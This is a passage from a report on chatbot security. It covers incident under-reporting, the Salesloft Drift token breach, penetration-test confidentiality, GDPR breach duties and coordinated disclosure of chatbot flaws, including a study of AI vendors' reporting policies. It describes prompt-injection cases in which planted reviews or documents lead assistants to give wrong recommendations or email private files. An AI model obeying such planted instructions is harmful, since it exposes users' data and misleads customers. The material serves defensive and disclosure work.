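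Deployers may also fail to recognise an injection. The dashboards that Kaya and colleagues examined mostly left out the retrieved passages behind each answer. If a hidden instruction in a review made a chatbot recommend the wrong product, the shop would see only the strange answer and might reasonably blame the model. The incident would then count as misinformation.

Even a well-understood attack can be recorded under another category. Respan explains that excessive agency covers damaging actions "regardless of what caused the model to misbehave". So if a planted document makes an assistant email private files to a stranger, a classifier could choose prompt injection for the cause, excessive agency for the permissions or sensitive information disclosure for the result. Prompt injection is especially likely to be recorded as something else because it is a method of attack, and people tend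 to report the damage. How the classifiers handled such overlaps could explain much of the gap.

Finally, practitioners may overrate prompt injection because they read about new attacks all the time and some of them sell defences. But the vote can differ from the incident count and still be sensible. A practitioner might rank a rare attack that could empty a mailbox above a common mistake that sends a traveller to the wrong platform. Patel makes the related point that the vote measures what worries practitioners, while the incidents show what has already caused harm.

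Cobalt's survey gives weak evidence of under-reporting. Respondents named prompt injection almost as often as improper output handling, so it didn't look rare when staff answered privately. The evidence is weak because there were few respondents, and they named data or model poisoning, which most companies would find hard to confirm, even more often.

A better test would compare deployers with different defences, such as websites using the plugin whose maker fixed the forged-history flaw and websites whose plugins still accepted forgeries. If good defences explain the low count, the second group should have noticeably more successful attacks per working chatbot. Someone would have to search both groups' logs for these attacks, because incident reports could again miss those that went undetected or were classified inconsistently. Until someone does this, poor detection and inconsistent classification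 seem likelier explanations than good defences, at least for ordinary customer-service chatbots.

### A breach through a chatbot's stored credentials

In August 2025, attackers stole data from customers of Drift, Salesloft's chat product for business websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. For this connection, Drift stored OAuth tokens, which let one program use another without a password.

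The Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, reported that the attackers used these tokens between 8 and 18 August to copy records out of Salesforce. They then searched the records for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud account keys. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft later said that the attackers had been inside its GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June. From there they had moved to Drift's cloud environment and taken the tokens.

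An audit limited to the conversation would have missed all of this, because the attackers didn't need to type anything into a chat window. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped them. A broader audit would have had several chances to find the problem, although different companies controlled the systems involved.

| Step in the attack | What could have exposed or limited it | Who could have arranged it |
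| --- | --- | --- |
| Entering the GitHub account | A review of accounts, permissions and unusual activity | Salesloft |
| Taking tokens from Drift's cloud environment | A test of how Drift stored and protected credentials | Salesloft |
| Copying records from Salesforce | A check of what Drift's account could read, and an alert for bulk exports | Each customer |
| Finding credentials in the records | A search for passwords and keys in support cases | Each customer |

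A customer's testers had no right to attack Salesloft's systems, so they probably couldn't have found the first two weaknesses. But they could have asked what a thief could do with Drift's token. If the token could read every support case but the chatbot only needed to create sales contacts, the customer could have removed the extra access before the breach.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the affected customers, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data, replaced them all and reported no sign of misuse. Customers had also pasted some of their own secrets into support cases, so the damage depended partly on what they had submitted years earlier.

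In ReversingLabs' article, Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth advises that an AI system's credentials should give access only to what the system needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. He is discussing models that have been tricked, but his advice applies equally to stolen tokens. Quick expiry would have helped less than the other two measures if the attackers also held refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both access and refresh tokens on 20 August, which cut off access through that connection.

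### Why an incident count is not a rate

The Drift breach is also hard to count. A database could list it as one incident, because one group attacked one supplier, or as more than 700, because that many organisations may have lost data. It could classify the breach under supply chain or excessive agency, or leave it out because the language model played no part. Each choice would change what readers infer about chatbots from the totals.

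Even with consistent counting, the totals wouldn't show how likely a chatbot is to suffer an incident. The number of recorded incidents in a year, C, depends on three things:

C = N × r × d

Here N is the number of chatbots in use, r is the average number of incidents per chatbot per year, and d is the share of incidents that reach the database. A deployer wants to know r, but the database gives only C, and nobody knows N or d with any precision. The table shows what 200 recorded incidents could mean under different assumptions.

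| Chatbots in use | Share of incidents recorded | Incidents per 100 chatbots per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000,000 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 2,000,000 | 1% | 1 |
| 50,000 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 50,000 | 1% | 40 |

The highest rate is 2,000 times the lowest, although the database looks the same in all four cases.

A rising incident count does not by itself show that chatbots have become less safe. The number of websites with one of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied grew by 68% in eight months. If each chatbot had stayed as safe as before, recorded incidents would still have risen by about 68%, and by more if journalists had become more interested in the subject.

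The records also mix actual harm with potential harm. An entry in a vulnerability database describes a software flaw, which may never have been used against anyone. Part of OWASP's collection came from such databases, although Invicti describes the collection as real incidents. The public index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries and a column for each entry's number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which suggests that it lists flaws as well as attacks. The OECD's entry on Lenovo's chatbot also records a flaw but no known loss.

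Mixing demonstrated flaws with incidents that harmed someone can distort comparisons between categories. Researchers can demonstrate a cross-site scripting flaw in an afternoon and get it catalogued, whereas a wrong answer usually enters a database only after it has embarrassed or hurt someone. One hundred cross-site scripting entries may therefore represent much less harm than one hundred entries for wrong answers. A more useful database would record separately whether someone found a flaw, demonstrated an attack on a test system, attacked a live system or caused a loss.

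To measure the incident rate, researchers would have to follow a known group of chatbots for a fixed period and check their logs, including those of deployers that had reported no incidents. Cobalt's survey started with a known group, but it relied on what respondents knew and were willing to report, and it wasn't limited to production chatbots.

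## What a tester may reveal about a client

Contracts keep most audit reports and deployers' logs private, though these would fill many of the gaps in incident records. Many testing firms publish their standard terms, and some publish a policy on the flaws they discover in other companies' products. Most of these documents cover all kinds of penetration tests, and clients can negotiate changes to them.

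### Who owns the report and who may read it

A client doesn't always own the report it pays for. Under Secarma's *Standard Security Testing Terms and Conditions* (2025), the rights in the results belong to the client, but Secarma keeps the copyright in the report. The client may copy the report for internal use but needs Secarma's agreement to send it to anyone else. Secarma will never agree to let the client send it to another penetration testing company, so a client that changes testers would have to pass on the old findings in its own words.

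ITL (2022) goes further and claims ownership of its reports and nearly everything in them. IOActive's *Disclosure Policy*, by contrast, treats flaws found in paid work as the client's property, usually along with the scripts and demonstration attacks written for that client. For a chatbot, the scripts can be more useful than the report, because the deployer needs them to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. Sprintlaw's *Penetration Testing Agreements in New Zealand*, a law firm's guide, advises businesses to settle the rights to reports, findings, scripts and repair materials before they sign.

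Confidentiality usually binds both sides. AI Lawyer's *Penetration Testing Agreement Template* forbids either party from sharing confidential information without written consent, and Secarma's terms protect the firm's testing methods as well as the client's passwords and network details. Definitions of confidential information vary, and QinetiQ's *Terms & Conditions for Penetration Testing Services* (2024) protect business information only if someone has marked or designated it as confidential. A client that explains its chatbot's design by phone should therefore confirm in writing that the explanation is confidential.

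Testers may be bound by a professional code as well as by their contract. The company version of the *Code of Conduct* (2024) from CREST, an international body that accredits security testing companies, bans members from disclosing any information about their clients, or the results of any assignment, without the client's specific approval. It makes exceptions for the law, regulators and the owners of official testing schemes. On a plain reading, even the fact that a company had its chatbot tested is confidential. OnSecurity's *Standard Terms and Conditions* (2024), by contrast, allow the firm to use its clients' names in marketing, so a client that wants to keep the audit confidential would need to have that clause removed.

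The consultants' version of CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) also forbids using data or research from one assignment in another. Coalfire's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reserves the right to use findings from one client's test in work for other clients. In practice, it is hard to separate acceptable reuse from unacceptable reuse. A tester who has seen one plugin accept forged messages will look for the same mistake at the next client, and can't be expected to forget it. Copying the first client's code or conversations into the second client's report would clearly be unacceptable.

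CREST can revoke a company's membership or a consultant's qualifications for breaking its codes. But the codes cover only its members and the people who work for them, and anyone can sell chatbot audits without joining.

### How long testers keep evidence

Testers collect more material than they include in their reports. QinetiQ calls client data that its testers come across "Captured Data", and its reports don't normally include personal data. Once the client has accepted the report, it can have the captured data deleted or archived. The archive is kept for up to ten years unless the client asks for something else. OnSecurity keeps its logs and all other client files for six years and then destroys them, probably because English law generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract. The fictional Atlas report promises deletion as soon as the client has signed it off.

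A log of the testers' actions can stay useful for years because, if the client later finds signs of an intrusion, the log can show whether the testers caused them. The chatbot's replies need to be handled more strictly because they may contain customers' words. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and family disputes, and removing their names often isn't enough to hide who they are. For example, a passenger who asks for a refund on her late husband's ticket for a particular train would still be recognisable to her family and the train company.

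Testing with invented customer data is safest. *GPT chatbot security audit*, an undated marketing page about an audit of an AI tutor, describes tests on a separate copy of the system containing realistic but made-up personal data. If a test on a live system brings up a stranger's conversation, the tester can note its ID, the time and the kind of data it contained, and leave the text in the client's logs. The client's engineers can then find the evidence without the tester keeping a copy that could be lost. A client without such logs may need a short excerpt, which the tester should delete after the retest.

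Testing tools can create further copies of a client's data. Some use a second language model to judge the chatbot's replies, and that model may run on another company's machines. Secarma needs the client's written consent to pass personal data to a subcontractor or send it outside the European Economic Area. QinetiQ promises not to use subcontractors to process captured data. A tester who sent real transcripts to a cloud model for scoring could easily breach either company's terms. The contract should either name any outside model the testers plan to use or limit outside models to invented data.

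Secarma also requires the client to confirm that it has obtained every consent needed to let the testers see personal data. A shop should check that it has them before it signs, because a customer who asked about a parcel probably didn't expect a security tester to read the chat. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, allows grounds other than consent for processing personal data, but the shop still has to identify one that applies.

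### Arguments for and against secrecy

Confidentiality encourages clients to be candid. A company that expects the report to become public has reason to hide its source code, exclude its weakest component from the scope or not commission a test. Confidentiality also gives the client time to fix flaws. Reports usually explain how to reproduce each flaw, so publishing one before the fixes are finished would give attackers instructions.

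The need for repair time justifies delaying disclosure, but not permanent secrecy. Once the shop's server checks who owns each order, the old finding is of little use to anyone attacking that shop. Secrecy may also encourage clients to be candid with testers. That reason lasts longer, because a client may still fear embarrassment over a flaw it fixed years ago. But some clients can be candid with testers and still publish the results. ExpressVPN gave its testers the source code and published the report, although it may have been unusually confident of a good result.

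Secrecy disadvantages people who never agreed to it. Customers can't tell a well-tested chatbot from an untested one, or from one whose owner ignored the findings. Other deployers can't learn from the flaws an audit finds. An auditor who had found the plugins' forged-history flaw in a confidential test, before Kaya and colleagues reported it, would have needed the client's permission to warn anyone else.

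The case for secrecy is strongest for the client's name and any unfixed flaws. It is much weaker for a general description of a mistake and its fix, which could help other deployers without exposing the client.

### Forms of partial release

| Form of release | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary or attestation letter | Whether the named tester confirms the dates, the scope and the stated result | How thorough the test was and which flaws remain |
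| Redacted report | The method, and the reasoning behind the visible findings | Whatever the client removed |
| Anonymised account | Whether the flaw is technically plausible | That it happened to a real client, and how typical it is |
| Pooled statistics | Whether the arithmetic is consistent | The choice of clients and the severity ratings |
| Full publication with consent | The findings, the client's replies and sometimes the fixes | That the report is complete |

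An attestation letter is a short statement by the tester that an audit took place. Deployers send one when a business customer asks for proof, partly because the full report contains sensitive details and partly because terms like Secarma's restrict forwarding it. A useful letter gives the dates, the version tested, the exclusions and the number of findings still open at each severity.

The audit of the AI tutor produced something similar for investors, a "green report" with the auditor's signature and a retest date. The audit had recorded 33 findings, eight rated critical and 11 high. The retest confirmed that the fixes blocked all eight critical findings, but the published account omits how many of the other 25 remained open. The investors' security check still passed without further questions about the AI.

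People who rely on an incorrect report or letter may have no claim against the tester. Armor's *Penetration Testing Supplemental Terms and Conditions* disclaim liability, as far as the law allows, for decisions that the customer or anyone else bases on a report. CREST sets standards for how its members work but doesn't guarantee their results.

A redacted report, such as Abacus Group's, lets readers judge the tests and the ratings. If the findings are numbered, a jump from four to seven shows that the client removed two. The client must delete the redacted text, not just cover it, because text under a black box in a PDF can still be readable.

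Anonymised accounts explain how a flaw works but offer little proof that a client's system had it. Quarkslab rebuilt its client's system as an imaginary medical assistant, citing confidentiality as one reason. A specialist could build a similar system and confirm that the attack works, but this would not show that the client's system had the flaw.

Pooled statistics such as Cobalt's hide individual clients well only when the groups are large. Suppose a firm announces that two of the three airlines it tested had severe flaws. If the airline without severe flaws knows which other two were tested, it can infer that both had them. A contract can allow the firm to use results in statistics but set a minimum group size, such as ten clients.

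Full publication, as with ExpressVPN's report, gives outsiders the most to check.

### How details can identify an unnamed client

A combination of ordinary facts can identify a company. The account of the AI tutor says a non-disclosure agreement covers the project, and it shows no screenshots or branding. It still gives the client's industry, its number of paying users, the model it used, how long the tutor had been running and the company's plans for a stock market listing.

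A made-up example shows how quickly such details narrow the field. Suppose a country has 600 hotel groups:

| Detail in the account | Share that fits | Groups left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has a chatbot | 1 in 5 | 120 |
| The chatbot can change bookings | 1 in 6 | 20 |
| It runs on a particular model | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| The group is looking for a buyer | 1 in 2 | 1 |

A combination of details can identify a client even if each detail fits many companies. A single rare feature can also be enough. If only one railway in a country lets passengers claim compensation through a chatbot, an account that mentions this function identifies the railway. Quoting the chatbot is also risky, because a reader may be able to find the same wording on the live site. Former employees and suppliers can recognise the client from even fewer clues.

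Before publication, the tester can remove details that don't affect the flaw, replace exact numbers with ranges and have the client read the draft. Changing the client's industry in the published account protects the client better but can mislead readers about the danger. A leak of conversations matters more at a clinic than at a shoe shop, so a tester who replaces one with the other should disclose the change.

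### A flaw in a supplier's plugin

Suppose a shop's auditors discover that the server of its chat plugin's supplier doesn't check whether a saved conversation belongs to the person requesting it. Anyone who sends the conversation's ID receives the text. The auditors prove this by using one test account to open a chat that belongs to another. Thousands of other sites use the same plugin, and the shop can't repair the supplier's server.

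The auditors' first duty is to tell their client promptly and fully about the flaw and advise it on limiting the damage. The shop could turn off saved conversations or remove the widget until the supplier fixes the server. The auditors shouldn't open another shop's conversations to prove that the flaw is widespread, because their client can't authorize that. If the supplier agrees, they could install the plugin on two test sites of their own and try to read one site's chats from the other.

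The supplier needs enough technical detail to reproduce the flaw, but not the shop's name or its customers' messages. Under CREST's code for consultants, testers "should" report serious flaws to the supplier or the owner of the system, "which may be the Client". CREST defines "should" as a recommendation and "must" as an obligation, and both of its codes use "must" for client confidentiality. A consultant who tells only the shop therefore complies with the code, even if the supplier never learns of the flaw.

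Testing firms have different rules for disclosing flaws they find in client work. Praetorian's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* bars the firm from pursuing a flaw found in paid work without the client's express permission. Coalfire requires the client's written permission unless the law compels disclosure. Under Fluid Attacks' *Disclosure policy*, the firm asks for the client's consent before it sends a report to the supplier. Under Tanto Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), the firm consults the client before any outside report. Pentest's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* calls for disclosure to the supplier in coordination with the client. None of these policies covers what happens to the other deployers if the client says no.

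Black Duck's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* assumes that the supplier will be told about a flaw. Black Duck reports it unless the client prefers to do so. In that case, Black Duck puts the client in touch with the supplier and also notifies CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, or a national equivalent. A client therefore can't keep the flaw secret just by offering to report it and then doing nothing.

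NCC Group's *Global Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2025) lets the firm tell a supplier about a critical flaw on its own judgement if this would prevent harm to other users and serve the public interest. The firm may tell the supplier only that the flaw exists and must not reveal anything likely to identify the client.

The NCC Group policy protects other deployers best, but in this case a supplier that learns only that a flaw exists may struggle to find it, and may also guess who the client is. Secarma, for example, requires its clients to get consent from any supplier that hosts part of the system, so under that rule the plugin company would already know that this shop had commissioned a test. The policy's limit to critical flaws could cause problems in other cases, because the same weakness can be minor on one site and critical on another.

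The auditors have no contract with the other deployers and probably no list of them. Warning a few would be unfair to the rest and might reveal the flaw before a fix exists. The supplier can protect every deployer by fixing its server, as one plugin maker did after Kaya and colleagues' report. It should then tell its customers what went wrong so that they can check their logs. If the supplier ignores the report, the auditors can turn to a coordination centre and eventually publish a warning that names the plugin but not the shop. According to its *Advisories* page, RedTeam Pentesting similarly publishes flaws found in clients' tests after consulting the client, provided that this doesn't compromise the client's security.

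A shop might refuse permission because it fears a dispute with its supplier, or because it doesn't want the press to connect it with a leak. It is much easier to settle the question before anyone has found a flaw. A clause could read:

> If the tester finds a flaw in another company's product, the client will report it to that company within five working days. If the client does not, the tester may report it. The tester may share the technical details needed to fix the flaw, but not the client's name, data or configuration. The client may delay the report by up to ten more days to protect its own system. Later publication will follow the tester's published disclosure policy.

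This gives the client time but no veto. The client should also make sure its contract with the supplier doesn't forbid reports to anyone else.

### When an audit uncovers a data breach

Confidentiality can't override a legal duty to report. Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data must report a personal-data breach to its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must normally tell the people affected as well. For a shop's chatbot, the responsible organisation is usually the shop.

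The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of a breach. European authorities take this to mean being reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, so finding a flaw alone does not start the 72 hours.

| What the shop learns | Likely position under the GDPR |
| --- | --- |
| The flaw exposed invented customers in a test, and the logs show no other use of it | No breach to report |
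| The tester saw a real customer's chat, and nobody else did | The shop must record any breach and assess the risk, which may be too low to report |
| The logs show that strangers opened customers' chats | A breach, which the shop must report unless it is unlikely to put customers at risk |
| The logs are missing or too sparse to tell | The shop must investigate promptly and may have to report on incomplete evidence |

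Tagwercher Web Application Security writes in the Atlas report that the theft of conversations through a planted document would have to be reported within 72 hours. That is probably right for a real attack, but a demonstration between two test accounts wouldn't start the 72-hour period.

The deadline includes weekends. If the shop confirms from its logs at 8 p.m. on a Friday that strangers have read customers' chats, it has until 8 p.m. on Monday. It can't wait for the audit report, which Secarma normally delivers within ten working days of the end of testing. OnSecurity promises to tell the client at once about any critical flaw that puts the system at immediate risk, and a chatbot audit should include a similar promise about any sign that real people's data has leaked.

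At this stage, the authority needs to know what happened, roughly how many people and records were involved, the likely consequences and what the shop is doing about them. It doesn't need the whole audit report, and the shop can supply missing details later. Secarma promises to give clients the information they need to meet such deadlines. The client is responsible for notifying the authority, although QinetiQ warns that in exceptional circumstances the law may require QinetiQ itself to report captured data to a public authority. QinetiQ would tell the client first where practicable.

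In the plugin case, the same law can also require the supplier to notify other deployers. A supplier that handles conversations on behalf of shops must tell those shops without undue delay once it becomes aware of a breach of their data. But this duty applies only if there is a breach, so a supplier that finds no sign that anyone exploited the flaw may never have to tell the shops that strangers could read their customers' chats.

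### Court orders and clients that refuse to act

A court can order either party to hand over a report. Secarma's terms require whoever receives such an order to tell the other party before disclosing the report, which gives the client a chance to object or ask the court to limit the order. OnSecurity's terms allow court-ordered disclosure without requiring notice, so a client may want to add that requirement.

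A client that refuses to fix a dangerous flaw presents a harder problem. Suppose the shop's order lookup reveals any customer's address, and the shop decides to leave it running until after the Christmas season. CREST requires its member companies to challenge a client in writing and spell out the likely consequences if the client overrules their advice and this would result in "danger or loss for the Client". The wording does not mention the shop's customers, who face the greater danger here.

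The tester can suggest a temporary measure that costs the shop less, such as switching off the order lookup while the chatbot keeps answering general questions. The tester can also take the warning to the shop's directors and decline to sign an attestation letter that leaves out the flaw. But publishing the flaw could breach the contract and end the tester's CREST membership. NCC Group's exception wouldn't apply, because it covers flaws in other suppliers' products and this one is in the client's own code.

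NCC Group's *Ethics in Professional Hacking* describes a profession as accepting "a duty to society as a whole", and lists confidentiality among its ethical standards. These can conflict when a tester finds a serious flaw in a client's system. The CREST consultants' code recommends advising government or regulatory bodies "appropriately" about serious flaws, but doesn't explain when this would justify breaking a client's confidence. Whistleblowing laws in some countries can protect an employee who goes to a regulator, whatever the contract says, but a testing company can't count on the same protection.

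A contract could also let the tester notify the data protection authority if a flaw that exposes customers' data remains unfixed for an agreed period after a written warning. Many clients would probably resist such a clause, and a tester that insisted on it might lose work to one that didn't.

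## How outsiders report chatbot flaws and how vendors respond

Researchers who weren't hired to find a flaw don't need a client's permission to talk about it. They usually practice coordinated disclosure, which means they tell whoever can fix the flaw, wait for a fix or an agreed date, and then publish. Security standards call the party that can fix the flaw the vendor. For a shop's chatbot, the vendor could be the shop, the plugin supplier or the model provider, depending on where the flaw is.

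The international standard for vendors is ISO/IEC 29147, which ISO (2018) describes as requirements and recommendations on disclosing vulnerabilities in products and services. It covers receiving and acknowledging reports, publishing advisories and coordinating with other vendors. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 29147:2020* (2020), has the same text. Researchers are more likely to use CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which is free and addresses both researchers and vendors. It does not claim to be a standard, and it presents its advice as what has worked since CERT/CC began handling reports in 1988.

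### From first contact to publication

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Remediation and deployment are often the same step for a hosted chatbot, but not for a plugin that each shop has to update itself.

The researcher first has to find a contact. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, recommends that websites list their security contact in a file called security.txt, kept in a standard place. If a site has no such file, CERT/CC suggests trying common addresses such as security@ or support@, the general contact form and the telephone. On rare occasions its staff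 have sent a fax or written to an executive. CISA advises vendors to keep flaw reports away from customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

CISA recommends that disclosure policies limit exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm a flaw. As in an audit, a researcher can use two test accounts to show that a chatbot reveals other people's conversations. Opening a stranger's conversation would greatly increase the legal risk while adding little to the proof.

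CISA suggests that vendors acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two to three business days. The vendor then checks whether the flaw is real, decides how urgent it is, and keeps the researcher informed. CISA also recommends that the vendor look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product and let the researcher test the fix. The vendor, the researcher or both publish an advisory after the fix. CISA wants advisories to be free to read without a login, and discourages vendors from fixing flaws without disclosing them.

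Asking about money can strain a reporter's first exchange with a vendor. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that inexperienced vendors may mistake a question about a bug bounty for a demand for payment. It recommends finding out whether a vendor pays bounties before putting much work into looking for flaws.

### Deadlines, and what to do when nobody answers

CERT/CC aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't extend the period by ignoring the email. CERT/CC will negotiate the date, and it may publish sooner if there is significant evidence that attackers are using the flaw. On the 45-day timetable, the report that Eurostar lost would have been due for publication on 26 July 2025, almost five months before its finders published.

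Other organisations allow longer. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, allows 120 days. Those who report flaws set these deadlines, and neither they nor the vendor are bound by the other's policy unless they accept it. However, a researcher who ignores the vendor's policy may lose the legal protection it offers.

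CERT/CC has different advice for different kinds of trouble:

| Situation | CERT/CC's advice to the researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody at the vendor can be reached | Publish, or ask a coordinator to keep trying |
| The vendor reviews the report and declines to act | The implied obligation to the vendor ends; publish or ask a coordinator |
| The vendor stops replying after earlier contact | Publish or ask a coordinator, once the vendor counts as non-responsive |
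| The vendor asks for more time | Consider agreeing if it has cooperated and explains the delay |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Stop waiting and publish whatever advice is available |

CERT/CC calls a vendor non-responsive when the researcher has tried repeatedly to make contact, at least two weeks have passed without a reply, and either the agreed publication date has passed or, if no date was agreed, six weeks have passed since the vendor's last reply. Even then, it recommends sending the vendor a copy a few days before publishing.

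The case for publishing an unfixed flaw is a little weaker for a hosted chatbot than for software people install. Someone who reads about a flaw in an installed plugin can switch it off, but a shop's customers can only stop using its chatbot. Publication still puts pressure on the shop, but a warning that describes the danger but not how to exploit the flaw would give customers nearly all the protection they can get.

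### What chatbots change

The vendor first tries to reproduce the flaw, but with a chatbot this can fail by chance. If an attack works one time in ten, an analyst who tries it five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing nothing wrong. The analyst would then more often than not close a genuine report as impossible to reproduce. A researcher who includes the success rate, such as "3 successes in 30 new conversations", gives the analyst a reason to keep trying.

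Disclosure policies can hinder such testing. CISA's examples of activities a vendor may prohibit include repeatedly accessing a system. This ban makes sense for someone who has broken into a database, but a researcher needs to send repeated messages to measure a chatbot's failure rate. A policy for chatbots could instead set a limit, such as 100 messages a day from an account the researcher has identified.

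A company may replace the model or edit the system prompt without telling anyone, and often there is no version number to check, so an outsider whose attack stops working can't tell whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that the name "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires these details, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

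It is also less clear when a chatbot flaw has been fixed. A permission check either stops a customer from reading a stranger's order or it doesn't, but a new filter might only cut an attack's success rate from 40% to 2%. The vendor could fairly call that a big improvement, yet an attacker who can retry freely would still have an even chance of succeeding within about 35 attempts. If the researcher then publishes the exact wording, readers get an attack that still works. It would be better for the researcher and vendor to agree on which fix must be in place before publication. For an assistant that can be tricked into sending email, that could be a server-side confirmation step, which the researcher can test without relying on the model's behaviour. The advisory can then give the remaining success rate and leave out the attack's wording.

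Finally, the same flaw can affect many companies, as when one jailbreak works on models from several providers. The CERT guide describes a more extreme case, a warning about a weakness in every classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) trained by a very common method. The inventors of the method couldn't repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of those products. CERT/CC generally recommends a shorter wait before public disclosure when many vendors are involved, because each additional vendor makes a leak more likely.

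An outsider often can't tell whether a flaw in an ordinary shop's chatbot comes from the plugin, the prompt or the model. The shop is the natural first contact because it can at least switch the chatbot off. CERT/CC advises vendors that receive a report about another company's component to redirect the researcher or contact that company themselves. A small shop may not know how to do either, so the researcher should ask which suppliers it uses.

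### What a useful report records

CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* asks for the exact product version, how the researcher found the flaw and how to reproduce it. Its CERT/CC checklist for newcomers also asks for the model version, the impact and any date by which the researcher plans to publish. A chatbot report needs somewhat more:

| What to record | Why the vendor needs it |
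| --- | --- |
| Date, time and time zone of each test | To work out which model and prompt were running |
| Web address or app version, and any model name or mode on display | To find the right product among several |
| Country, language and whether the researcher was logged in | To recreate the conditions |
| The conversation ID and the full conversation, including earlier turns | To find the matching log entry |
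| Successes and total attempts, each in a new conversation | To know how many times to try |
| What the test showed and what the researcher only suspects | To judge severity |
| Any personal data that appeared, and what happened to the copy | To decide whether there was a data breach |
| Other products that probably have the flaw, and who else knows | To coordinate the fix |
| Plans to publish | To set priorities |

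A report should give the total number of attempts, including failures. If a researcher tries 200 wordings and reports only the one that worked, the vendor can't tell whether the chatbot fails often or almost never. If the report includes the chatbot's statement about which model it is, it should label that statement as unverified.

Few reporting forms include a question about publication. Longpre and colleagues found one only on the CERT/CC and Google forms, although the people who receive reports told the researchers that this information was critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

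### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists by the research firm Gartner. They searched for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and in security.txt files. They also compared archived versions of the policies to track changes up to August 2025.

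No reporting channel was found at 96 of the 264 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure programme that didn't pay, and 21 companies gave little more than a contact address. Model providers did best, with only 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. That is 18% of the whole sample and 29% of the 168 that had any document to mention them in. The percentages for particular flaws, which are the study's most quotable results, rest on far smaller numbers:

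| Flaw | Mentions as in scope | Mentions as out of scope | Share in scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying the model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The figure "71% accept prompt injection" means that 10 of 14 mentions accept such reports. If each mention comes from a different company, fewer than 4% of the 264 companies explicitly welcome reports of prompt injection, and about 1% explicitly welcome reports of jailbreaks. For hallucination, one of seven mentions is an inclusion, which is 14%. The paper's introduction gives 17%, which is the one inclusion divided by the six exclusions. With numbers this small, one company changing its policy would move the prompt injection figure by seven points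 and the hallucination figure by 14.

The order of the rows is more informative than the percentages. Companies nearly always accept a flaw when they define it by its result, such as someone reading data they shouldn't, but are much less consistent when they define it by technique. A researcher who has used prompt injection to read another customer's order is therefore better off reporting unauthorised access to data and describing the injection as the method. Model extraction is probably high on the list because it threatens the vendor's own property, as Piao and colleagues suggest.

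They sort the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies, 17%).** These explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage reports and give definitions, examples or testing guides. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to an ordinary list with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI, send AI issues to a separate address or form that pays nothing.
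- **Silent (115 companies, 44%).** Their policies don't mention AI. For 49 of them, the bug bounty platform that hosts the policy has categories for language-model flaws, so a researcher can at least file the report under the right heading.
- **Restrictive (103 companies, 39%).** This group consists of the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse reports about AI.

The restrictive label is harsh on the 96 vendors, some of which may be young companies that haven't written a policy yet. Vendors can also still fix AI flaws when their policies don't mention AI, as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did with a prompt injection flaw.

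The rewards suggest that companies that accept reports of AI flaws take these flaws about as seriously as others. Of 33 bounty programs that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

The study leaves out companies that merely install a chatbot on their websites, as most shops do. The sample includes a few consumer businesses, such as Priceline and Skyscanner, both among the nine that encourage reports. They are unlikely to be typical. Piao and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that smaller companies using off-the-shelf AI haven't addressed AI flaws in their policies, so probably fewer than 18% of ordinary deployers have a suitable channel. The plugin makers that Kaya and colleagues contacted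 had ways to receive reports, but most did nothing.

### How the policies compare with recorded incidents

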